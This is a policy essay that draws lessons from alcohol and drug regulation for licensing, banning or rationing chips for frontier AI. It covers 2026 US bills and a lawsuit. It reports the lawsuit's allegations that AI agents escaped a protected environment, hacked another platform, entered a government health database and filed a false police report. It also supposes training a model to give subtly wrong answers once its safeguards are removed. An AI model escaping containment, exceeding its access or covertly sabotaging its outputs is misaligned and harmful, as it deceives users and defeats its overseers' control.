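In *The Effects of Prices on Alcohol Use and its Consequences*, Xu and Chaloupka (2011) describe two systems for controlling alcohol sales. Monopoly states run the wholesale trade or the shops for some drinks, usually spirits. Licence states leave the trade to private firms but often limit competition, for instance by giving one distributor the exclusive right to supply a territory. Several studies found that exclusive territories made beer more expensive. Two studies compared prices between monopoly and licence states. One found slightly higher prices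 in monopoly states, and the other found the opposite.

When large retailers legally challenged wholesale pricing rules in Maryland and Washington, the states had little published research to support their argument that the rules reduced excessive drinking.

### Evidence on shops and bars

Researchers know much more about what happens when states loosen their control of sellers. In the best-known early case, drinking and alcohol-related crashes both rose after North Carolina began to let bars and restaurants sell spirits by the glass (Gruenewald, 2011, *Regulating Availability*). Studies of privatisation in five other states found similar effects.

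In 2012, the Community Guide, a series of American public-health reviews, pooled 17 studies of the privatisation of alcohol sales. Sales per person of the newly privatised drinks rose by a median of 44%, while sales of drinks that stayed in state shops fell by only about 2%, so people were mostly buying more alcohol rather than switching from state shops. The middle half of the estimated increases ran from about 5% to more than 120%. Privatisation also tends to change the number of shops, their hours and their prices together, so these studies can't show which change mattered most.

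Gruenewald reports that areas with more bars have more assaults and drink-driving, and that alcohol sales rise with the number of outlets wherever researchers can measure local sales. It is hard to tell how much of this the bars cause, because they open where people already want to drink, and cheap rents draw them to poorer neighbourhoods that may have more violence anyway. Newer studies follow the same areas over time and account for the influence of neighbouring areas. They strengthen the case that bars cause some of the harm, though studying the effects of a sudden change in the law would provide better evidence.

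In 2008, the authorities in Newcastle, Australia, made city-centre pubs close at 3am instead of 5am, and later relaxed this to 3:30am. *Effects of restricting pub closing times on night-time assaults in an Australian city* (Kypri et al., 2011) compared the city centre with nearby Hamilton, which kept its closing times. Recorded assaults fell from 99 to 68 a quarter in central Newcastle and rose from 23 to 26 in Hamilton, a relative reduction of 37% for central Newcastle.

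Drinkers could respond to shorter hours by drinking earlier or on other days. Gruenewald thinks this matters less than researchers once feared, but American evidence is scarce because states usually change opening hours together with other rules. A 2010 Community Guide review concluded that adding two or more hours increases harm, and found too little evidence to judge smaller changes.

### Evidence on taxes

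Alcohol taxes work by raising prices, and sellers tend to raise them by more than the tax. Xu and Chaloupka cite estimates that a 10-cent tax increase adds 12 to 42 cents to the price, depending on the drink and where people buy it.

Economists measure how drinkers respond to price with price elasticity, the percentage change in consumption when the price rises by 1%. A review of 112 studies put the average at −0.46 for beer, −0.69 for wine and −0.80 for spirits, so a 10% rise in the price of beer would cut beer drinking by about 4.6%. Another review, of 40 studies that used total sales, found much smaller responses, including −0.17 for beer. Heavy drinkers respond less than most people. A review of ten studies found an average elasticity of −0.28 for measures of alcohol abuse, and some earlier estimates were close to zero.

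The evidence on road deaths is less consistent. Early studies found that higher beer taxes reduced fatal crashes, particularly among young people. But when researchers repeated one analysis with data from 1984 to 1992 instead of 1982 to 1988, they found no significant link between taxes and drink-driving. Two other studies found little relationship between beer taxes and road deaths, and their results changed with the statistical model. One explanation is that states had raised their drinking ages by the later period, so tax had become a smaller part of what made it hard for teenagers to get alcohol. Another is that some studies counted every fatal crash, including those that didn't involve alcohol. Studies of night-time crashes, which more often involve drinking, usually found larger effects.

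Alcohol taxes probably reduce drinking, but the size of their effect on deaths is uncertain. American governments have mostly let these taxes weaken. Inflation cut the real value of the federal beer tax by about four-fifths between 1951 and 2009, even though Congress raised the rate in 1991.

Almost all of this research concerns how much alcohol reaches drinkers, and at what price. It provides little evidence on whether licensing distillers makes whisky safer. The federal permit applies in every American state, so there is no state without it to use as a comparison. The research also can't show whether licence conditions make a bar more careful, because shorter hours and fewer outlets reduce harm even if staff behave as before.

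### Drug approval

Medicine regulation offers a closer model for licensing a dangerous product. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed about 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, Congress also required evidence that a new drug works.

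The FDA's control starts well before a drug is sold, and the company developing it has to produce the evidence throughout. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then tells the agency how it plans to test it on people. The FDA has 30 days to object and can halt a trial later. Trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The agency then weighs the benefits and risks for a particular use, such as controlling severe pain. It can refuse the drug, restrict it, demand more studies or withdraw it years later.

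Approval requirements can reduce the number of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number introduced each year. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain in that period, so the American law probably caused only part of the decline. Approval can also fail to prevent harm. The FDA approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995, and much of the damage that followed depended on how the company promoted it and how doctors prescribed it.

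This system would be hard to copy for AI because the FDA judges a drug against the disease it is supposed to treat, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has not approved, and almost every use of a chatbot is like one of these.

Rare failures are a further problem, much as they are in medicine. A trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. If an AI agent does something dangerous in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but an agent that handled 100 million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day. Drug regulators deal with rare side effects partly by collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. The developer of a hosted model could also collect reports and repair the model quickly, but this would work only if the first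 failures were small.

### Where an AI licence could apply

A training licence would require a developer to get permission before building a model above a certain size. This check would come earliest, but the regulator would have the least evidence, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Requiring approval before release would let the regulator test the finished model, though by then the developer may have been using it internally for months.

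A deployment licence would apply to a business that uses a model in a risky field. A hospital might need one before letting a model read scans, and could lose it for ignoring the model's errors. Most of the alcohol evidence concerns sellers such as bars, whose position is similar to a deployer's, but it supports a deployment licence only loosely. Closing bars earlier reduces harm by reducing drinking, whereas a hospital licence would try to make scan readings more accurate without reducing their number.

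The three-tier system itself would be a poor model for AI. A rule that stopped OpenAI from running ChatGPT might weaken its incentive to make the product habit-forming, but the firm that saw the product's failures would no longer be the one able to fix them.

A tax on AI use has a similar limit. It might reduce harms that grow with use, such as automated scams, but it would apply the same rate to safe and dangerous models. The government could charge more for riskier models, as Trout's insurance scheme would, but it would then need much the same risk estimates as a licensing authority.

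### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration already comes close to approving models before release, though no statute requires such approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from a left-leaning think tank, describes the events. On 2 June an executive order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing of AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider release. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it.

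Several proposals in Congress would give this a legal basis. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out duties that increase with the size of the company. Any frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new model. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with access to their unredacted records.

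In the July version, the government licenses these verifiers, not the developers. If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with fresh findings. Violating an order could cost $10m a day.

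The standard for verifiers resembles the FDA's. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer to reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to quantify either the benefits or the risk.

The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 other or related AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

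In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design products to prevent catastrophes, and a government power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

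*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the updated FRONTIER Act with two stronger proposals that appeared in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

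Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan in November called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It combines compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

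| Proposal | Main check on a model | Power to stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Private verifiers assess the largest developers | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophe, including during development | Referred to committee in July; Trahan has announced an update |
| Senate draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risk | Government could block release | Talks stalled in September |
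| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Government could refuse approval | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal or public use | Commerce Secretary could block release | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and outside tests | Government could block risky training | Published proposal |

### Who gains from licensing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Evidence from alcohol gives this worry some support, since exclusive territories raised beer prices. Higher prices at least discourage drinking, but they would not make an AI model safer.

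The usual reply is to exempt small firms. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill's tiers as a way to match duties to a developer's size. A developer counts as large only if, over three years, it has spent at least $1bn on AI and earned more than $50m. The top tier requires $10bn of spending and more than $5bn of revenue.

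These thresholds protect start-ups, but they could also exempt some large developers. A laboratory that spent $10bn on models for its own use and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework, audit and outside verifier requirements unless an affiliated company had enough revenue. The Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have fewer ways to learn that one was necessary.

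Governments can also use licensing to favour their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It proposes public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a quick hearing at which the government has to justify its order. Such a hearing is a better safeguard than an unpublished framework, but a developer that expects to need approval again next year may hesitate to sue.

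### What the regulator can know

Developers know far more about their models than any official. Drug regulators face a similar knowledge gap, so they require companies to supply the evidence. Evaluators inside AI companies could narrow the gap further, because they would see failures that a company might leave out of a report.

Private verifiers can offer higher salaries than a government, but developers hire their own verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act includes rules on conflicts of interest to counter this. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and proposed an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to be strict, provided that the failure is discovered before a disaster.

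Someone still has to supervise the verifiers, and the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the scheme. Deadlines also matter. One 2026 bill would give a new AI Safety Board 45-day access to models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a framework for compulsory testing by CAISI, warned that the developer could release its model if the testers ran out of time. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency would in effect approve models by default. If release had to wait for the agency's approval, understaffing would delay every model, including safe ones.

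### Models outside the gate

Requiring approval before release does not prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted rules on containing models. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports and others in asking the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and public use (ARI, 2026).

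The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cover internal use, but only after someone has noticed an imminent danger. The same is true of a separate House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's tests would come earlier, before internal use. Even these tests might be too late if a model caused harm during training, and that possibility is the best argument for some control over training itself.

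A regulator loses most of its power over an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies. Supporters of licensing can argue that this makes a check before release more valuable. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of a model's weights as a change that may call for a new risk assessment. But an American approval requirement can't stop a developer abroad from publishing a similar model. Training methods also improve, so training a dangerous model may eventually take fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the July bill. The bill would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it.

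### Five questions about licensing

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? It does in most of the alcohol studies, which is why limits on bars and shops can work. A deployment licence could help with similar AI harms, such as a hospital relying on a model for scans it reads badly. If the harm arises during training or internal use, only a licence or order that binds the developer can reach it.

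2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? A licensed hospital can compare the model's readings with later diagnoses. A developer applying for approval can report what its tests reveal, but a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will probably not be among the results.

3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? Developers of hosted models can do both, so the threat of losing a licence gives them something useful to do. For an open-weight model, the condition has to apply before the release.

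4. Is one failure survivable? Newcastle could change its closing times, count the assaults and change them again. Lawmakers could adjust deployment licences in the same way. The case for approving frontier models in advance rests on harms that would not allow a second attempt, and for those no alcohol study can show how well approval would work.

5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? Privatisation barely reduced sales of other drinks, and the evidence on opening hours suggests that drinkers don't simply shift their drinking to other times. An AI user who can't get an American model may need only a few minutes to download a foreign one. Licensing American developers will therefore do more about accidents inside their own laboratories than about customers who are determined to misuse a model.

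## Bans and limits on supply

A licensing authority can block one AI model or one whisky and leave the rest on sale, while a ban covers the whole class of product. Lawmakers can ban making, selling or possessing the product, or they can instead limit something its makers need.

| Rule | Alcohol or drugs | AI | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making | Distilleries close | Nobody trains models above a set level | Use what already exists |
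| Ban on selling | Bars and shops close | Developers can't offer the model to customers | Make the product and use it themselves |
| Ban on possession | A bottle at home is an offence | Holding a copy of the model's weights is an offence | Very little, if the police enforce it |
| Limit on inputs | Pharmacies ration cold medicine that people turn into methamphetamine | Governments control advanced chips | Anything that doesn't need the input |

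A ban on selling AI models does not prevent harm that a model causes during testing, before anyone has bought it. A ban on training or a limit on chips could prevent that harm.

### What Prohibition banned

From 1920 to 1933, the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, transport, sale, import and export of intoxicating drink. The Volstead Act, which put the amendment into effect, counted anything with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. Drinking remained legal under federal law, though local laws were often stricter, according to *Prohibition in the United States*. The act restricted possession but exempted drink that people kept at home for themselves, their families and their guests. It also allowed wine for religious services and liquor for medical use.

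The strictness of Prohibition surprised many of the people who had voted for it. Blocker's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), a historian's essay reprinted in *Skeptic* magazine, explains that many supporters drank at home and mainly wanted to close the saloons. Several states had already banned sales while letting residents order liquor by post. Congress set the 0.5% alcohol limit only after the states had ratified the amendment, and brewers had expected moderately strong beer to stay legal.

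The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and, under the ban, none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85%, and most of the survivors made industrial alcohol. Small producers and smugglers took over much of the trade. Grape growers also benefited, because the law let them sell concentrate that customers could turn into wine.

### How much people drank

Nobody kept sales records for illegal alcohol, so researchers estimate consumption from records such as arrests for drunkenness, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes. Tax records show roughly how much Americans drank before and after Prohibition. Researchers can use those years to measure how much cirrhosis deaths changed when drinking changed, then apply the same relationship to Prohibition. For example, if a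 10% fall in drinking usually went with a 5% fall in cirrhosis deaths, a 20% fall in deaths would suggest drinking had fallen 40%.

Cirrhosis deaths and drunkenness arrests can be misleading measures of drinking. Cirrhosis deaths fall quickly when heavy drinkers stop, because a damaged liver partly recovers, but a new heavy drinker may take decades to die of the disease. The death rate could therefore greatly understate a rise in drinking in the late 1920s. Arrests respond faster, but they also depend on how many drunk people the police choose to arrest.

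In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), the economists Miron and Zwiebel used mortality, mental health and crime statistics to estimate that drinking initially fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. Consumption was about the same just after repeal and returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the next decade.

Blocker describes a deeper and longer decline. Before Prohibition, Americans of drinking age each consumed up to 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year. Consumption was 1.2 gallons just after repeal and did not pass the old peak until the early 1970s. Blocker takes this as evidence that a generation learned to drink less under Prohibition. But the Depression had left many people with little money for drink in 1934, and tax records omit bootleg sales, so the drop to 1.2 gallons probably overstates the ban's effect.

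Researchers disagree most over how much of the decline Prohibition caused. Liver deaths were already falling steeply in the late 1910s, before national Prohibition began, while many states were adopting their own bans and the federal government was restricting distilling to save grain for the war. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) compared states over time and estimated that constitutional Prohibition cut cirrhosis by about 10–20% and that the earlier state bans had little effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron) concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking after allowing for other influences, and may have increased it.

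Americans almost certainly drank less in the early 1920s than they had ten years before. By the end of the decade, Prohibition itself was probably reducing drinking by much less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests, but the evidence doesn't support the popular belief that it achieved nothing.

Repeal provides another test, because counties could choose whether to allow alcohol again. In *Legalise it*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021) attribute 4,493 extra infant deaths a year to the end of federal Prohibition. They have some evidence that problem drinkers drank more during pregnancy. Infant mortality rose about as much in dry counties next to wet ones as in the wet counties. A county could keep its ban and still lose most of the benefit, because residents could drive to a neighboring county to buy alcohol.

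### Poisoned alcohol

Factories still needed alcohol during Prohibition for products such as paint and solvents. Manufacturers added chemicals to make this industrial alcohol undrinkable, and bootleggers hired chemists to remove them. In the mid-1920s, federal officials responded by requiring far more methanol, a poison that is hard to remove by redistilling. They hoped to keep industrial alcohol out of the drinks trade, but bootleggers sold it anyway.

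Estimates of deaths from poisonous alcohol during Prohibition range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year, and the methods behind them are unclear. After repeal, deaths in American cities from accidents other than car crashes fell by an estimated 3,277 a year, probably in large part because fewer people were drinking poison. This decline partly offsets the infant deaths that Jacks and colleagues attribute to repeal.

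The policy also changed the kind of risk that drinkers faced. Whisky made from industrial alcohol could blind a person after a single glass, even if they drank it at home. Officials had added this intrinsic risk to discourage drinking, and the people it hurt often had no way of knowing what was in their glass.

A developer could try something similar by training a model to give subtly wrong answers once someone removes its safeguards. This might frustrate a criminal, but it could also injure a patient whose clinic unknowingly bought a product built on the altered model.

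### Whether bans favour stronger products

Opponents of drug bans often argue that bans push suppliers towards stronger products. A smuggler's costs and chance of arrest depend largely on the bulk of the cargo, so smugglers favor products that fit more doses into the same space. Beer is mostly water, so it fared badly under Prohibition. Blocker reports that beer drinking collapsed while spirits drinking reversed a 75-year decline. The average drink became stronger, but Americans still drank less spirits than before the ban, and total drinking fell.

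A paper from the libertarian Cato Institute says that Prohibition led many drinkers to switch to opium, cocaine and other dangerous drugs. Figures for alcohol would not show this switch.

The ban on heroin can't by itself explain when fentanyl took over in the United States. Heroin was banned there in 1924 and the law hardly changed for 90 years, but fentanyl took over only in the 2010s. Fentanyl's strength does seem to support the argument strongly, since it is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin by weight and one kilogram can replace 50. For *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, Montero, Bourgois and Friedman (2022) followed drug users on the streets of Philadelphia from 2007 and Tijuana from 2018. They trace the spread of fentanyl partly to supply networks that already existed on the two coasts. Cheap laboratory production also mattered, since fentanyl makers don't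 need poppy fields.

Bans probably give suppliers a lasting reason to prefer compact drugs, but suppliers can switch to one only when it is available and they know how to make it. The argument about bulk doesn't apply to AI models, because a dangerous model is no harder to smuggle than a harmless one of the same size. Limits on chips might have a similar effect, however. A developer that can get only a few chips has a strong reason to find ways to train a stronger model on less hardware, and once others learn those methods, the limit becomes less effective.

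### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

People can make methamphetamine in a kitchen, but they usually need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which come from a large and complex industrial process. Governments have therefore tried to control the few factories that make these chemicals, and the factories' customers, instead of thousands of kitchens.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of ingredients used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property crime or violence.

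This was one of the largest sudden cuts in the supply of any illegal drug in a rich country, but prices were back to normal within four months. Most of the benefit was gone within eighteen months, when purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels.

Other records support only parts of this account. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), by Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, reviewed an earlier study that had found similar falls in hospital admissions in three western states. Among men arrested in San Diego, the share testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. National emergency-room cases involving the drug fell by 31% after the 1995 rules, while cases involving other drugs rose slightly, so a general decline in drug use is an unlikely explanation. But methamphetamine deaths in six cities barely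 changed, and the price series that Reuter and Caulkins used showed no increase in 1995, which is hard to reconcile with a tripling. However, those price data come from purchases by law enforcement and are known to be very noisy.

Reuter and Caulkins also criticise judging such rules by the size of their initial effect. The total harm prevented before suppliers adapt should be weighed against burdens that may be permanent. For example, a patient with a cold may still have to ask a pharmacist for the tablets long after illegal drug makers have found another source.

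Later limits on methamphetamine ingredients show how suppliers adapt. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing these ingredients. Shops had to keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most states made buyers show identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that acted at different times. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but domestic production fell by only about 25% because small laboratories were affected most. Closing laboratories was useful in itself, since making methamphetamine is hazardous and leaves toxic waste. But workplace and hospital drug tests showed no fall in use, and the price adjusted for purity didn't rise. Imports from Mexico increased at about the same time.

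Methamphetamine producers had already adapted to several rounds of federal rules. A 1988 law controlled the ingredients as bulk powder, so producers bought tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993 and other products in 1996, but exempted blister packs, so producers switched to those. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, when ingredients became scarce in Mexico too, producers there imported related chemicals that Mexican law didn't cover and relied more on recipes that need no ephedrine.

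### Calls to halt frontier AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing AI that could far outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement included no method for measuring or enforcing the limit.

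On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The groups want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones by themselves.

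The complaint relies on a California law against unfair business practices. The groups say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That last claim may be important because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property.

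Much of the evidence concerns harm that did not involve a malicious customer. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs describe hundreds of AI agents that escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform, which they say OpenAI noticed days later. The complaint also lists unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the companies' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

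The order the groups want would still let the companies use and sell access to the existing models that allegedly did these things. The case for the order is that more capable models would do worse, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. The court would also have to decide what counts as "more capable", since a new model might write better software than its predecessor but be worse at hacking.

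The order would at least apply to development, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a new model for internal use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, is much weaker. EconoTimes reports that it calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no compulsory timetable or penalty.

### Would an AI ban fail as Prohibition did?

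The argument that it would has four premises:

1. People will still want the product after the ban.
2. Other suppliers can make it.
3. Governments can't find and stop enough of those suppliers at a cost the public will bear.
4. What those suppliers make will be at least as dangerous as what the ban removed.

If all four hold, the ban leaves the harm roughly where it was and hands the trade to people whom regulators can't see.

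Most of this was true of alcohol under Prohibition. Demand survived, a still was small enough to fit in a shed, and some of the replacement drink was poisonous. Enforcement was also weak. Blocker explains that the amendment split the job between the federal government and the states, and that the ban's main backers did not insist on adequate federal funding. Even so, illegal drink replaced only part of the legal supply, at least at first. The argument holds only if the replacement is nearly complete, and under Prohibition it took years to get close to that, if it ever did.

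Voters elected a supporter of Prohibition as president in 1928. They turned against the ban in the Depression, when repeal promised tax revenue and jobs, rather than because everyone agreed it had failed to stop drinking. A halt to frontier AI would face the same economic pressure much sooner if a large part of the economy had come to depend on AI investment.

A different reading of Prohibition favours narrower bans. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* concludes that partial prohibitions can bring substantial health benefits with acceptable drawbacks, even without heavy enforcement. Blocker thinks a ban that allowed beer and light wine might have survived. The order sought in San Francisco is also partial, since the public would keep today's models. Demand for more powerful models would come mainly from AI companies, investors and governments. Some of them want these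 models mainly because they expect a rival to build them first, and a ban that covered everybody might weaken that part of the demand.

### What a frontier developer needs

The main objection to the argument from Prohibition is to its second and third premises. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which very few firms can buy and run, whereas a bootlegger needed sugar, yeast and a boiler.

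Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a leading Nvidia chip from 2023 manages in practice. One chip would take nearly 8,000 years, so finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they might draw 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A site like that needs a grid connection, many construction workers and a very expensive order from a chip supplier.

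The chips are also easier to trace than the finished model. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. In principle, a few governments could require sellers to record every large purchase and could send inspectors to check how buyers use the chips.

The supply of ephedrine had a similar bottleneck, and controls on it worked for about eighteen months. Chip controls may work for longer, because building an advanced chip factory is much harder than finding another source of ephedrine. But ephedrine is used up in each batch of methamphetamine, while the same chip can be used to train models for years. Controls on new chips therefore do little about the millions already in data centres, unless governments also inspect those sites.

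Companies have already found ways around limits on chips. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that just met the rules, so American officials tightened the rules a year later. Methamphetamine makers similarly used medicine sold in blister packs to get around limits on ingredients, though they were breaking the law and Nvidia was not.

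### Cheaper training, open weights and rival states

Better training methods would weaken a ban on training just as they would a licensing threshold. If the computing needed to train the same model halved every year, the 29,000 chips in the example would fall to about 900 after five years and fewer than 30 after ten. Inspectors might find 900 chips but would have little chance of finding 30. The ban's threshold would therefore have to fall over time, and the ban would eventually cover ordinary businesses. Halting frontier work could slow the improvement in training methods, because the same companies do much of the research on efficient training, but it would not stop university researchers or hobbyists.

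Falling training costs limit how long a ban on dangerous AI models can hold, but a five-year delay could still be valuable if researchers spent it learning how to control such models. If they didn't, the world would face the same danger five years later, when training would be much cheaper.

A ban on training new models would leave every downloaded copy of an open-weight model in circulation. Under the Volstead Act, Americans could keep drinking the alcohol they had stored at home before the ban until it ran out, but downloaded models don't get used up. Banning possession would legally cover these copies, but the police would have to search personal computers to enforce it, and many people who had downloaded a model for ordinary work would become offenders.

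A ban by one country, like a dry county's ban on alcohol, doesn't stop supply from outside. The San Francisco case covers only companies that an American court can reach, and Chinese developers already publish capable open-weight models. A rival state is also much harder to stop than a bootlegger, because it can build chip factories and keep inspectors out of its data centres. But bootleggers could make money while their customers went blind from tainted liquor. If a frontier model might escape its developer's control, it also endangers the government that hosts the developer, which gives that government some reason to accept a ban that also binds its rivals.

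A partly successful ban may be worth less for AI than it was for alcohol. A ban that removes a third of all drinking probably prevents a good share of the deaths from alcohol. Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 10%. If a ban stops three of the developers and the other two carry on as before, it falls to about 4%. But if the remaining two rush to exploit their lead and their risk rises to 5% each, the total returns to about 10%. The outcome depends on how careful the remaining developers are, which alcohol statistics don't measure.

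The comparison with Prohibition is weakest as an argument against a training ban that all the main chip-making and AI-developing countries enforce. It is a much stronger argument against a court order that binds five American companies, because developers elsewhere could continue and catch up.

### Five questions about bans

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? Prohibition tried to prevent harm that began with a drinker by closing down the suppliers. A ban on training would also prevent accidents during testing, but a ban on selling would not.

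2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? A ban on making doesn't depend on one, which is its main advantage when nobody can predict how a new model will behave. A limit on chips does need someone to notice unusual orders, and a chip seller is well placed to do that.

3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? A chip maker can refuse to supply a secret training site. A developer under a ban can stop training, but neither company can do anything about weights that people have already downloaded.

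4. Is one failure survivable? Americans tried Prohibition for nearly fourteen years and then reversed it. Lawmakers can reverse a ban on training as well, at the price of delayed medicines and other benefits. They may be unable to reverse the damage from a model that should never have been trained.

5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? The methamphetamine trade took four to eighteen months to recover from the 1995 crackdown. Most AI users would notice little, because they could keep their existing models. The developers are the ones who might move, and a halt would have to last longer than it takes to build a large data centre in another country.

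## Minimum ages

Unlike a ban, a minimum age stops only people under a certain age from buying a product. The product stays the same, and adults can still buy it. The duty to check ages falls on the seller because a bar, unlike a brewer, deals directly with customers.

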